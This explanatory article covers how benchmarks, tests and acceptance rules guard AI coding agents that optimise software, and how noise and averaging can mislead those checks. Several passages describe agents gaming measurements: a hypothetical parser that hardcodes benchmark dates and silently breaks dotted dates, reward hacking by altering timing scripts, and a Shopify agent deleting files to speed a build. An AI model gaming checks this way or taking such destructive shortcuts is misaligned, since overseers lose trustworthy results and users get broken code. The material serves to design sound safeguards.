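# Benchmark suites and correctness tests as guards on AI agents that optimise code

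## What happens when an AI agent is asked to make code faster

Optimising software means changing a program so that it runs faster while doing the same thing. Programmers have long done this by hand, on everything from database engines to GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor to do a task such as one matrix multiplication. They now also give this work to coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

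An agent asked to make code faster can revise it hundreds of times while nobody reads much of the code. It can produce speedups that exist only on the cases the benchmark measures, or change what the program does without anyone noticing. The usual defences are benchmarks that cover enough cases and tests that cover enough behaviour. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have only begun to settle whether these are the main defences and how much gets past them.

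### One pass through the cycle

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, built a fairly complete version of the loop, which wraps around an ordinary coding agent. Part of the work falls to the agent and part to a harness, the code that runs the tests and benchmarks and reports the results. One pass goes roughly like this:

1. The harness profiles the program. A profiler interrupts the program at fixed intervals, 100 times a second in PerfAgent, and records which function was running. A function that turns up in 80% of the snapshots accounts for about 80% of the running time, so that is the place to look.
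2. The agent edits the source code, usually somewhere near that function.
3. The harness builds the edited program. If the build fails, the error message goes back to the agent.
4. The harness runs the tests. PerfAgent selects only the tests that the edit could affect, because the full suite of a large project takes too long to run after every attempt. Failures also go back to the agent.
5. The harness times the program on a workload, meaning a set of inputs and operations chosen for timing, and divides the old running time by the new one. The result is the speedup: 2× means twice as fast, and anything below 1× means slower.
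6. An acceptance rule settles whether the change stays. This is the condition, stated in test results and timings, that a change must meet. PerfAgent keeps the fastest of the attempts that passed the tests.

In one of their runs the target was a text-replacement function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. The agent's first two attempts added shortcuts around the existing code and reached 1.40× and 2.36×. The profiler still showed most of the time going into creating a separate object for every piece of text, so on the third attempt the agent wrote a dedicated routine in C, which reached 5.56×. Removing a repeated length calculation brought that to 5.87×. The fifth attempt came out at 5.85×, and the harness went back to the fourth. (A gap that small could easily be noise.)

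A simpler loop may check only for crashes and speed. An engineer at Shopify, the e-commerce company, described a first version that measured a build time of 19.1 seconds and then had the agent try one idea at a time. It kept changes that made the build faster and discarded those that crashed or slowed it. The instructions included the line "NEVER STOP LOOPING". The agent found real waste, and the build ended up 65% faster. But the agent also sometimes deleted a lot of files. Deleting files makes a build faster, so the loop did not reject these changes, and the engineer had to remove them by hand.

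### What the two suites contain

A benchmark suite is a collection of workloads with a fixed way of timing them. Rebar, for example, times a range of searches by regular-expression engines, which are programs that search text for patterns. A workload can also be one long job. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets coding agents 32 optimisation tasks, one of which is a simulation of air flowing round a wing section that has to complete 250 iterations on a mesh of 10,216 elements. Timings alone don't show whether the answers are right, so a program that quickly returned wrong answers would still do well on them.

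A regression test suite checks that behaviour which used to be right is still right. A typical test pairs an input with an expected result, and either passes or fails. Liquid, Shopify's open-source template engine, has 974 unit tests, each covering one small piece of behaviour. Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, argues that an agent's run of about 120 experiments on Liquid would not have been possible without these tests.

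Benchmark suites and correctness tests tend to use different inputs. People choose typical workloads large enough to time for benchmarks, and small inputs and edge cases for tests. For most programs, nearly all possible inputs appear in neither, so neither directly checks how the optimised code handles them.

### How this differs from writing a feature

An agent asked to make code faster starts with a program that already works. This program is the reference implementation, and the faster version must keep its behaviour. Differential testing checks this by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Nobody has to write down the expected results in advance, because the original program produces them. Someone who asks for a new feature has only a description of it, and the tests are a second attempt to describe it.

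Someone still has to decide which parts of a program's present behaviour the faster version must preserve, because that behaviour includes its bugs, its error messages and the last few digits of its arithmetic. Liu and colleagues decide this task by task. A faster program has to match the reference within a stated numerical tolerance and write complete output files, and in some tasks it must also recover from a saved checkpoint in a new process.

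The other difference is that a program can measure success as a number. Willison observes that a benchmarking script turns "make it faster" into a goal an agent can act on. The harness can compare two timings without human supervision, which is much harder to arrange for "make the settings page clearer". But the code must be faster as well as correct. When Liu and colleagues ran 16 agents on their 32 tasks, 472 of the 512 outcomes passed the correctness checks, and only 346 of those were also at least 1.25× faster. The other 126 would have counted as successes in an ordinary coding test.

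The speedup also depends on the machine and set-up. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *PERFOPT-Bench* that a change can speed up code on one processor architecture and slow it down on another. Liu and colleagues changed only the build and runtime settings for one version of the molecular simulator GROMACS and got speedups ranging from 0.29× to 2.12×. A claim of "2× faster" is therefore incomplete without the input, machine and settings.

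Agents often submit optimisations without a performance figure. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,130 performance pull requests by agents and 1,130 by people (a pull request is a change submitted for a project's maintainers to accept). Among those that reported validation, only 50.9% of the agents' and 52.4% of the people's gave a performance figure. The pull requests also rarely gave figures for trade-offs, such as the extra memory a program needs when it stores results for reuse. Agents are not clearly worse than people here, but a plausible explanation is not enough when an agent runs in an unattended loop.

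### A date parser that passes every check

Suppose a program has a function that reads dates in two notations. The month comes first in dates with slashes, so 03/04/2026 is 4 March, but the day comes first in dates with dots, so 03.04.2026 is 3 April. Reading any date takes 400 nanoseconds. The benchmark reads ten dates, all with slashes, a million times each, which takes 4 seconds. The thirty tests also happen to use only slashes.

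Someone tells an agent to make the function faster. The agent adds a table of the ten benchmark dates and their answers. The new code changes any dots in a date to slashes, so that each date has a single spelling, and then looks it up in the table. If the date isn't there, the new code passes the version with slashes to the old code. The benchmark now takes 0.4 seconds, which is ten times faster, and all thirty tests pass. The change therefore satisfies the rule "keep the change if the tests pass and the benchmark is faster".

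| Input | Old time | New time | Speedup | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten benchmark dates | 400 ns | 40 ns | 10× | Right |
| Any other date with slashes | 400 ns | 440 ns | 0.91× | Right |
| 03.04.2026 (not in the table) | 400 ns | 440 ns | 0.91× | Wrong: 4 March, not 3 April |

The harness measures only the timing in the first row. None of the steps is strange on its own. Storing answers for reuse and converting inputs to one form before looking them up are both standard optimisations. A person reading the change would probably spot the ten dates at once, but might well miss the dots.

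### Three failures in one edit

An optimisation overfits when it speeds up the measured cases but not other cases of the same kind. For example, a date parser might become ten times faster on the ten dates in the benchmark but no faster on other dates. Rerunning the benchmark, however carefully, won't expose this, because the gain on those ten dates is real. A held-out case, which is a test or workload that the agent never sees and gets no feedback from, would expose it. For the parser, this could be a few hundred other dates.

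A performance regression is a change that makes code slower. Overfitting needn't involve one, since the unmeasured cases could have stayed as fast as they were. Here they got slower, because every date outside the table now takes an extra 40 nanoseconds for a failed lookup. A date in the table takes 360 nanoseconds less, so the new version is faster overall only if more than one date in ten is in the table. A program that reads dates from all over the calendar runs slower with the "10×" version.

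The parser's new handling of dotted dates is a correctness regression, a change for the worse in behaviour. It now reads 03.04.2026 as the wrong day without raising an error, and it fails on 25.12.2026 because there is no month 25. A single test with a dotted date would catch this, as would differential testing if the inputs included dotted dates, but timing the code or adding more tests with slashes would not. Deng and colleagues list narrow testing as one of three common failings of agents that optimise real projects. The resulting patch is fast on the target workload but may silently break edge cases elsewhere.

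Whether the table itself is a fault depends on the job. If the program only ever reads the dates of ten public holidays, the table is sensible specialisation, which means deliberately making a program fast for one declared kind of input, though the dots would still be a bug. Cui and colleagues leave this boundary to case-by-case judgement, but they offer a test for benchmarks meant to measure general speed. If the benchmark's data is replaced with equivalent data, the same idea should keep a similar gain, and the ten-date table would keep none.

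A related term, reward hacking, means raising the measured score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the task. The date table arguably qualifies, since all its speed comes from prior knowledge of the benchmark's inputs. Altering the timing script would clearly qualify.

### Why the problem grew in 2025 and 2026

People gamed benchmarks long before language models existed. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the software engineer Dan Luu recalls processor makers hunting for compiler tricks to speed up one particular calculation in a standard suite. That took skilled engineers a lot of time, whereas now "an LLM and loop can just do it". In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu writes that such work became drastically easier in November 2025 or a little before, and that anyone who can type a few sentences can start it. These claims rest on one engineer's experience.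 Real optimisations have become easier to produce as well as fake ones, so there are more of both to check.

The runs have also become long. Liu and colleagues allow each agent eight hours per task, and Luu left one working on a regular-expression engine for a month with almost no supervision. Outside optimisation, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic reproducing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, work on a scale where nobody reads every intermediate step.

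Human review has not kept pace with AI-written code, even in ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. The number of pull requests grew 3.1× over its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5×. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one reviewer comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

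The study covers a single company that is unusually keen on AI, and its figures include every kind of change, not just optimisation. The rate at which developers reverted changes stayed flat, so the study is not evidence that more faults got through. But the revert rate reflects only faults that somebody noticed. If no test contains a particular date notation, a fault that makes those dates come out a month wrong could go unnoticed for quite a while.

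## The acceptance rule that decides which changes are kept

When nobody reads most of an agent's changes, the acceptance rule is the main safeguard against bad ones reaching the finished program. The first version of the Shopify loop accepted any change that ran and was faster, so deleting files counted as progress. Most published systems use a stricter rule with separate requirements for speed and behaviour.

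### The rule as a formula

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, write the task as a minimisation with a condition attached. Call the reference implementation $f$, the agent's version $f'$ and the workload $B$, and let $t_B(f')$ be the time that $f'$ takes on the workload. The task is then:

$$\text{minimise } t_B(f') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f'(x) = f(x) \text{ for every input } x$$

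The agent should make the code as fast as it can without changing its behaviour. A version that changes even one answer is rejected, however fast it is.

No harness can run a program on every possible input. Ye and colleagues require a machine-checked proof instead, but most systems rely on tests, which means settling for a weaker condition:

$$f'(x) = f(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in } T$$

Here $T$ is the set of test inputs. *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind for GPU kernels. It rejects any kernel that is incorrect on any case in a fixed set, "regardless of speed". The date parser met this weaker condition while misreading dates with dots.

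Acceptance rules also define unchanged behaviour differently, and not only in their numerical tolerance. In *FormulaCode* (2026), a set of optimisation tasks on real codebases, a change is valid if the changed code passes every test that the original code passed. An agent may therefore alter behaviour that was already failing a test.

Even the strict condition doesn't prevent overfitting. Suppose someone fixes the dots in the date parser but leaves the table of ten dates in place. The parser now gives the right answer for every date, so it meets the condition, but it is still ten times faster on the benchmark and slower on everything else. Ye and colleagues describe the general construction, in which a fast version handles inputs that meet some test, the old version handles the rest, and every call spends time on the test. For the parser, the added time is the failed lookup, and correctness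 checks can't determine whether the speedup justifies it.

### One score for speed and correctness

Many systems combine the two parts into a single number. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a typical one, for GPU kernels that a language model rewrites over many rounds. With slightly simpler symbols, the score of a kernel on $n$ cases is:

$$S = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n} \times (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)$$

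Here $p_i$ is the kernel's speed on case $i$ as a fraction of the maximum the hardware could sustain, and $c_i$ is 1 if the kernel's output on that case is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first bracket is the geometric mean of the speeds. The second is 1 if every output is right and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong output makes the whole score zero. The harness keeps a new kernel only if its score is strictly higher than the best so far.

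A kernel that reaches 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 on three cases scores 0.2, the cube root of the product of those values. A version that is twice as fast on every case scores 0.4, but if it gets even one case wrong, it scores 0 and the harness discards it. A version that reaches 0.8, 0.4 and 0.08 scores about 0.29, so the harness keeps it even though it is slower on the third case. A similar slowdown was accepted in one of Gallego's runs, where Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a grid-based physics simulation. The new kernel ran at 0.96× on both of the larger grids, but the loop kept it because of its gain on the smallest one.

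Systems differ in which correct changes they keep. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also gives a wrong kernel zero, but it keeps a correct one even if it only equals the best so far. In a seven-day run at the chip company NVIDIA, its agent explored more than 500 directions, which yielded 40 kept versions. Kundu and colleagues require a gain above a set margin, which also gives some protection against timing noise. They let the agent continue from a correct kernel that is slightly slower than the best, since it may lead to a faster one, but they don't record it as the new best. A separate, fixed program, rather than the agent, makes all these decisions.

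Acceptance rules also differ in how they treat wrong answers. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a harness that times a kernel only after the kernel has passed five stages of correctness checks. If every wrong kernel scores zero, one with nine right answers out of ten scores the same as one with none, so the agent can't tell from the score that it is getting closer. The system in *Beyond Experience* (2026), which writes kernels for a type of AI chip, instead ranks candidates by the share of tests they pass and compares speed only between candidates with equal shares.

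*CANN Bench* (2026) gives partial credit, with a weight of 0.2 for compiling, 0.3 for correct answers and 0.5 for speed. A kernel that gives a wrong answer loses only the points for that case. This is reasonable for grading models on a hard task, but it would be a bad acceptance rule, because a kernel that is very fast on nine cases and wrong on the tenth could outscore a slower one that is right on all ten.

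The scores also value the same speedup differently. Under a geometric mean, every doubling counts equally. Liu and colleagues instead score the share of the old running time that the agent saved, so 2× earns 0.5, 4× earns 0.75 and 20× earns 0.95. A wrong program and a correct one that is no faster both earn zero, which suits an acceptance rule because there is no reason to keep either. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) reports the speedup only over solved tasks, those where the agent got every graded input right. An agent that solved only a few tasks could do well on that measure, so readers also need the success rate.

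### Two task sets with a human expert to match

Much of the evidence on agents that optimise whole codebases comes from two sets of tasks, GSO and SWE-fficiency. Both are built from changes by human developers that made popular open-source libraries faster. The agent gets the code from before the change and tries to match the developer's speedup.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks from 10 codebases, including NumPy and the data-analysis library pandas. The agent sees one script that uses the slow function. At scoring time, the harness also runs hidden scripts that use the function in other ways. Each script times the code and compares its output with the reference. The agent succeeds if its patch passes every correctness check and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup.

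Shetty and colleagues combine the speedups from the scripts with a harmonic mean. In effect, the agent's version may take at most about 5% longer than the expert's, averaged over the scripts. They rejected the geometric mean because agents could game it. Speedups of 0.1× on one script and 1,000× on another have a geometric mean of 10×, even though the first script now takes ten times as long. Their harmonic mean is 0.2×.

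The correctness check can be weak. Shetty and colleagues give an example script for NumPy's text-replacement function, the same function that PerfAgent made 5.87× faster. The script times word replacement on thousands of strings, made up of every line of a Project Gutenberg book and 1,000 random strings. It then checks only how many strings were returned and whether the first five are correct, so a patch that garbled the sixth would pass. Other scripts may well check more.

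In the 2025 experiments, the strongest model, Claude 4.0, produced a correct patch on 70% of the tasks but met the 95% bar for matching the expert on fewer than 5%.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) collected 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. The agent gets the script that the harness will time, and there are no hidden timings. The correctness tests are the library's own tests that exercise the code the expert changed, about 54,000 per task on average. The agent has to work out which tests matter, as a developer new to the project would.

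The score is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert reached 5× and the agent 1.2×, the agent scores 0.24. A patch that fails a test scores as if the agent had changed nothing, which here is 1 divided by 5, or 0.2. A broken patch therefore scores almost as well as a small real improvement. This scoring roughly matches what an acceptance rule does in practice, since the project discards a failing patch and keeps the old code.

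The tests rejected many of the patches that agents had submitted as finished, from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45% for GPT-5 mini. Of the stronger models, GPT-5.2 produced faster code than the expert on 52% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 43%.

An agent can tune its patch to the script it was given without lowering its score on SWE-fficiency, but on GSO that patch may fail the hidden scripts. Deng and colleagues think this is why agents match the expert much less often on GSO.

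### PerfAgent's five rounds

Deng and colleagues ran PerfAgent on GSO and on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. The agent had up to five rounds per task and a budget of $5.

Before the first round, the harness runs the given script repeatedly for ten seconds under the profiler. It drops the samples that come from preparation, such as loading data, and adds up the rest by function. For each function, it records the time spent in the function itself and the time including everything the function calls. This helps the agent choose between making a function faster and calling it less often. A separate call to a language model summarises the result, because the raw output would overwhelm the agent.

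The agent then edits the code until it signals that it has finished. An ordinary coding agent would stop there, but PerfAgent intercepts the signal, rebuilds the code and runs the selected tests. It selects these tests with a tool that records which lines of code each test runs. For the pandas tasks in SWE-fficiency-Lite, this cut the average number of tests from about 165,000 to about 32,000. Deng and colleagues had already run each suite five times in random order and removed every test that failed in any run, so that the agent wouldn't try to fix failures it hadn't caused.

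If a build or test fails, the next round begins without a new profile. If everything passes, the agent gets the measured speedup and a new profiler summary of its own version, and the harness prompts it to continue. The timing covers only the first run of the script, so that the agent gains nothing by storing results for later runs.

On GSO, builds or tests failed on 53 tasks in the first round and 5 in the fifth, while the harmonic mean speedup rose from 2.5× to 6.4×. A few huge speedups can't account for that rise, because a harmonic mean gives them little weight.

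The tool that selects the tests tracks only Python code, but many of the best optimisations in these libraries are in C. On the NumPy tasks in GSO, it selected an average of 109 tests out of about 34,000, and on the two tasks from llama.cpp, a program for running language models, it selected none. A fault in compiled code can therefore get through all five rounds. In the experiment, the task set's own tests could still catch such a fault at the end. A project using such a loop would need to run its full test suite before accepting the final patch.

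### What tests add to the loop

Deng and colleagues also ran the loop with parts of the feedback removed. The table gives the percentages of tasks on which the final patch was correct, was at least 1.2× faster than the original, and matched the expert, meaning it was correct and reached at least 95% of the expert's speedup. All runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenHands is an ordinary coding agent without the loop.

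| Feedback after each round | GSO: correct | GSO: 1.2× faster | GSO: matches expert | Lite: correct | Lite: 1.2× faster | Lite: matches expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop (OpenHands) | 88.2 | 46.1 | 20.6 | 82 | 47 | 27 |
| Timing only | 91.2 | 67.6 | 33.3 | 80 | 64 | 49 |
| Timing and tests | 96.1 | 47.1 | 24.5 | 93 | 64 | 49 |
| Timing and profiler | 95.1 | 70.6 | 36.3 | 83 | 73 | 59 |
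| All three (PerfAgent) | 96.1 | 77.5 | 44.1 | 90 | 83 | 75 |

GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and newer models would presumably score higher, so the differences between the rows matter more than the levels.

On SWE-fficiency-Lite, adding tests to the timing feedback raised the share of correct patches from 80% to 93%. The share that matched the expert stayed at 49%, and the share that was at least 1.2× faster stayed at 64%. A wrong patch never counts as matching the expert, so test feedback can raise that rate only if the agent repairs a fast but broken patch and the patch stays fast. Most of the repaired patches seem to have given little speedup.

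Correctness tests act as a constraint, so a failing test shows that a change is wrong but not where the program spends its time or what to try next. With Kimi-K2, a weaker open model, the full PerfAgent loop raised the share of correct patches on GSO from 64.7% to 89.2%, but the share matching the expert's performance rose only from 9.8% to 10.8%, which is one more task.

On GSO, giving the agent tests without a profiler made the results worse. The expert-matching rate fell from 33.3% to 24.5%, or nine tasks, and 21 fewer tasks ended up at least 1.2× faster. Deng and colleagues ran each set-up once, so the nine-task drop could partly be luck, but the drop of 21 is harder to put down to chance. The agent may have spent its rounds on repairs, since a round that ends in a failed test brings no new information about speed. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate also fell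 on tasks where the expert had changed compiled code, for which the selection tool would often have found few tests to run. The agent may have chosen safer edits once it knew that it had to pass tests, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

Tests helped with speed only when the agent also had a profiler. Adding them to timing and profiling raised the expert-matching rate from 36.3% to 44.1% on GSO and from 59% to 75% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that the profiler leads the agent to try more ambitious rewrites, which break more easily, and test feedback helps it get them right.

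More attempts alone don't explain PerfAgent's gains. Deng and colleagues compared it with the best of five separate OpenHands runs. They used the hidden tests to pick the best run, which no real user could do. On GSO, the best of five matched the expert on 26.5% of tasks at about $11 per task, while PerfAgent matched the expert on 44.1% at about $3.

### How the wording of the goal matters

An agent also needs a goal and a stopping point. *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) describes months of experiments with this. Max Woolf, a data scientist, wanted fast versions of machine-learning algorithms in Rust, a programming language known for speed and memory safety. One of the first was UMAP, which compresses data with hundreds of columns into a few dimensions. He had Claude Opus 4.5 write it from scratch, along with benchmarks at several input sizes,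 because an optimisation that helps on small data may not help on large data.

At first Woolf reran the benchmarks himself after every change. When that became tedious, he told the agent to keep going until the benchmarks stopped improving and the code was as "fast as it can be". The agent tweaked a few of the algorithm's settings, gained little speed and stopped.

In his next prompt, Woolf told the agent to measure the existing code first and then make all the CPU benchmarks "atleast 1.2x faster" than that baseline. He also forbade hacking the benchmarks and using Rust's `unsafe` feature, which turns off some of the language's safety checks. This time the agent kept optimising after reaching 1.2×. He reports total speedups of 2× to 20× across his experiments, depending on the algorithm, though later, stronger models contributed to those figures.

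Woolf's account is one person's experience, and the second prompt differed from the first in several ways. For example, it fixed a baseline and made the agent report its progress against it after every round. The number alone may therefore not explain the improvement, but other evidence is consistent with Woolf's account. Ma and colleagues found that agents tended to stop at the first measurable speedup. When agents fell short of the expert, they had typically used no more than half of the 100 actions they were allowed. Deng and colleagues found that telling an agent to keep going was not enough, because without a concrete target it tended to stop again after a marginal change.

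The wording also affects which results count as success. "All benchmarks at least 1.2× faster" applies to each benchmark separately, so a large gain on one input size can't offset a loss on another, as it can with a geometric mean. The fixed baseline stops the agent from measuring its progress against a slower version it wrote earlier. But this prompt puts no condition on the program's output, so an agent could meet the target with a version of UMAP that gives worse results, unless a separate test caught it.

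## Telling a real speedup from noise and combining many benchmarks

A program rarely takes exactly the same time to run twice, so a harness that keeps every change with a lower measured time will keep some changes that have no effect on speed. A harness also has to combine timings from many benchmarks into one decision. The usual method is to average them, but the average can improve even when a change slows down most of the benchmarks.

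### Why timings vary

A program competes with everything else on its machine for processor time, memory bandwidth and space in the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. The first run is often slow because the cache doesn't yet hold the program's data. Processors also lower their clock speed when they get hot. A delay of 20 milliseconds hardly matters in a job that takes a minute, but adds 20% to one that takes a tenth of a second.

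Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) introduced PIE, a dataset of slow and fast C++ solutions to programming-contest problems, in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*. They timed 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a tool made for precise timing. Every speedup should have been 1×, but the mean was 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91×. Part of the 12% comes from taking the arithmetic mean of ratios, since errors of 2× and 0.5× cancel out but have a mean of 1.25×.

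*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1.91× figure as the spurious speedup on identical code but omits the "top 5%". The figure was measured on small programs in one set-up in early 2023, and a careful harness now does much better. When Liu and colleagues ran the unmodified programs from their 32 tasks through their own scoring, the speedups ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×, with a median of 0.999×. That is good enough for their 1.25× threshold but not for a rule that accepts 2% gains, because one unchanged program came out almost 8% slower.

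Short tests on a busy machine are unreliable. Chambon and colleagues train models by rewarding them for fast code, and their original tests took 0.088 seconds on average. When they reran unchanged code on machines that were also training the models, its rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentile points.

### Steadier timings

Chambon and colleagues moved the timing to separate machines and generated tests with larger inputs. With their final ranking method, a program's score varied by about 3 points across repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

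When jobs share a machine, the harness can pin each one to its own processor cores. For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues give each job four virtual cores on physical cores that no other job uses, along with the memory closest to them. The software that manages the jobs runs on other cores. Three scoring runs of the same patches on this set-up gave overall scores within 0.5% of one another. Individual timings vary more than the overall score, in which their errors partly cancel.

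Other remedies concern the order and number of runs. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a third set of optimisation tasks on real codebases, has a fairly full protocol. The harness first runs three tests as a warm-up and ignores their times. It then runs each test 20 times and drops the outliers. It also times the original code again at every evaluation, instead of reusing older timings, so that both versions run under similar conditions.

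Alternating the two versions also reduces the effect of changes in processor speed. If a harness runs the old version ten times and then the new version ten times, and the processor slows by 3% between the two sets, the new version looks 3% slower. If the harness runs them in pairs and swaps which goes first, the slowdown affects both about equally. It can then compute a speedup for each pair and take the median. Medians help because interruptions can make a run much slower, but nothing makes it much faster. Nine runs of 1 second and one of 3 seconds have a mean of 1.2 seconds and a median of 1 second.

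A significance test estimates how easily noise alone could have produced the difference. He and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the timings together and checks whether the new version's tend to be lower. They then cut the old timings by 1%, 2% and so on until the new version is no longer significantly faster. The largest cut at which it is still significantly faster is the gain they credit, and a test counts only if that gain exceeds 5%. Ma and colleagues use a simpler rule, admitting a task only if the expert's change saves more than twice the standard deviation of the new timings.

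A harness can also avoid timing programs on real hardware. Shypula and colleagues ran their programs in gem5, which simulates a processor in detail and gives a deterministic program the same running time on every run. *ECO* (2025) still timed PIE programs this way. But gem5 is too slow for long workloads, and Shypula and colleagues had to leave out test cases that took more than two minutes. Counting the instructions a program executes takes less computation and is almost as repeatable, but as Chambon and colleagues note, the counts diverge from real running time. For example, a program may execute more instructions but finish sooner because it splits its work across eight cores, or execute fewer but spend longer waiting for memory.

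### The best of a hundred useless changes

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, none of which affects speed, and the harness measures each speedup with a standard deviation of 2%. Most of the results will lie within 2% of zero, but the best will look about 5% faster. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this effect. When all $K$ candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, it reduces to:

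$$\text{expected gain of the apparent winner} = \sigma \times \kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurements and $\kappa_K$ is the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.5 for 100. With 100 candidates and a $\sigma$ of 2%, $\sigma\kappa_K$ is about 5%.

Measuring the winner again removes the false gain, because the change won through a favourable error in its first measurement and the new errors are independent of that one. If the harness runs it 16 more times and averages only the new results, the standard deviation of the average is 2% divided by the square root of 16, or 0.5%, so the new figure will almost certainly lie within 1.5% of zero. The first result has to stay out of the average, since combining it with a single fresh run would still leave an apparent gain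 of about 2.5%.

A loop that accepts one change after another can do worse. Suppose it times the current version afresh alongside each candidate and keeps whichever measures faster. About 50 of the 100 useless changes will pass, with an average apparent gain of 1.6% each. Multiplied together, these gains give an apparent speedup of 2.2×, though the program is no faster than before. Timing the final version against the original would reveal the error.

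Comparing each candidate with the best recorded time lets through far fewer useless changes, about four in a hundred, but it can also reject real improvements. If a lucky run sets a record that is 5% too low, a change that is really 3% faster has only about a one-in-six chance of beating it.

Hu and Tang measured the effect of selecting on noise in loops where language models rewrite their own instructions. The noise comes from scoring on a small set of questions rather than from timing. With 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 points, and with 256 by 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter acceptance rules did not produce better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher. Fresh measurements therefore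 make the reported result more accurate, but they don't necessarily improve the result itself.

Timing noise probably explains many of the speedups first measured during the construction of SWE-Perf. He et al. started from 102,241 pull requests and timed the projects' own tests three times before and three times after each usable one. In 1,696 pull requests, at least one relevant test ran more than 30% faster. When they repeated the timing with warm-up and 20 runs, only 140 showed a stable gain of more than 5%. A single version of one library has over 220,000 tests, so some were bound to look much faster by chance. The second round also used five processor cores instead of one, which may account for part of the drop.

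*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) found in a simulation that AI agents were poor at deciding when to repeat a measurement. The simulation gave five language models 60 noisy laboratory measurements to find the best protein variant. Three models used 75% to 94% of their measurements to re-test candidates and so explored too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% on re-tests and often chose its winner from a single reading. Giving it a final round of re-tests recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by choosing the wrong candidate. The task did not involve code and the models had no tools, so coding agents may do better. But a harness can take the decision away from the agent by fixing the number of timing runs in advance.

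### Averages that hide slowdowns

Even with perfect timings, a harness needs a way to combine them. Suppose a change makes one benchmark 8× faster and slows nine others to 0.9× their old speed. The geometric mean is

$$(8 \times 0.9^9)^{1/10} \approx 1.12$$

which is a 12% gain, although nine of the ten benchmarks got slower. Other ways of combining the same ten speedups give quite different answers:

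| Method | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.61× |
| Geometric mean | 1.12× |
| Harmonic mean | 0.99× |
| Median | 0.90× |

If each of the ten benchmarks used to take 10 seconds, the harmonic mean of their speedups is the old total time, 100 seconds, divided by the new total, 101.25 seconds. Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for GSO because agents could game the geometric mean.

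Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, defends the geometric mean for benchmark suites. In his view, the harmonic mean wrongly treats the benchmarks as one long job in which every second counts equally. The programs in a suite are usually separate, and a program's running time is a poor guide to its importance. This is a reason to use the geometric mean, which counts every doubling equally. The harmonic mean also gives large gains so little weight that it could never rise above 1.00× in the example above, even if the first benchmark took no time.

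Both arguments are sound for their purposes, but changing the mean doesn't solve the problem for an acceptance rule, because the harmonic mean can hide a slowdown too. If nine benchmarks become 1.2× faster and the tenth takes twice as long, the harmonic mean shows a 5% gain. Anyone whose work resembles the tenth benchmark gets a program half as fast. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects all three means as summaries of overall speedup. It argues that an optimisation should ideally show no slowdown on any benchmark, at a stated level of confidence.

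An acceptance rule can combine the two ideas by setting a target for the average and a limit on the slowdown in each benchmark. With speedups $s_1$ to $s_n$, it might require:

$$(s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)^{1/n} \geq 1.05 \quad \text{and} \quad s_i \geq 0.97 \text{ for every } i$$

The change in the example meets the first condition but fails the second nine times. The rule would also have rejected the physics kernel that Gallego's loop kept, which ran at 0.96× on both larger grids.

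Limiting the slowdown on each benchmark requires more precise timings than limiting the average slowdown. Suppose a change leaves the speed of ten benchmarks the same, and each is measured with a standard deviation of 2%. Each benchmark then has about a 7% chance of appearing more than 3% slower, so a rule that rejects a change if any benchmark appears that much slower would reject about half of such changes because of noise. Averaging four measurements per benchmark halves the standard deviation and cuts the share of wrongly rejected changes to about 1%. Some real improvements also involve a slowdown that the project would accept, and then a person has to grant an exception.

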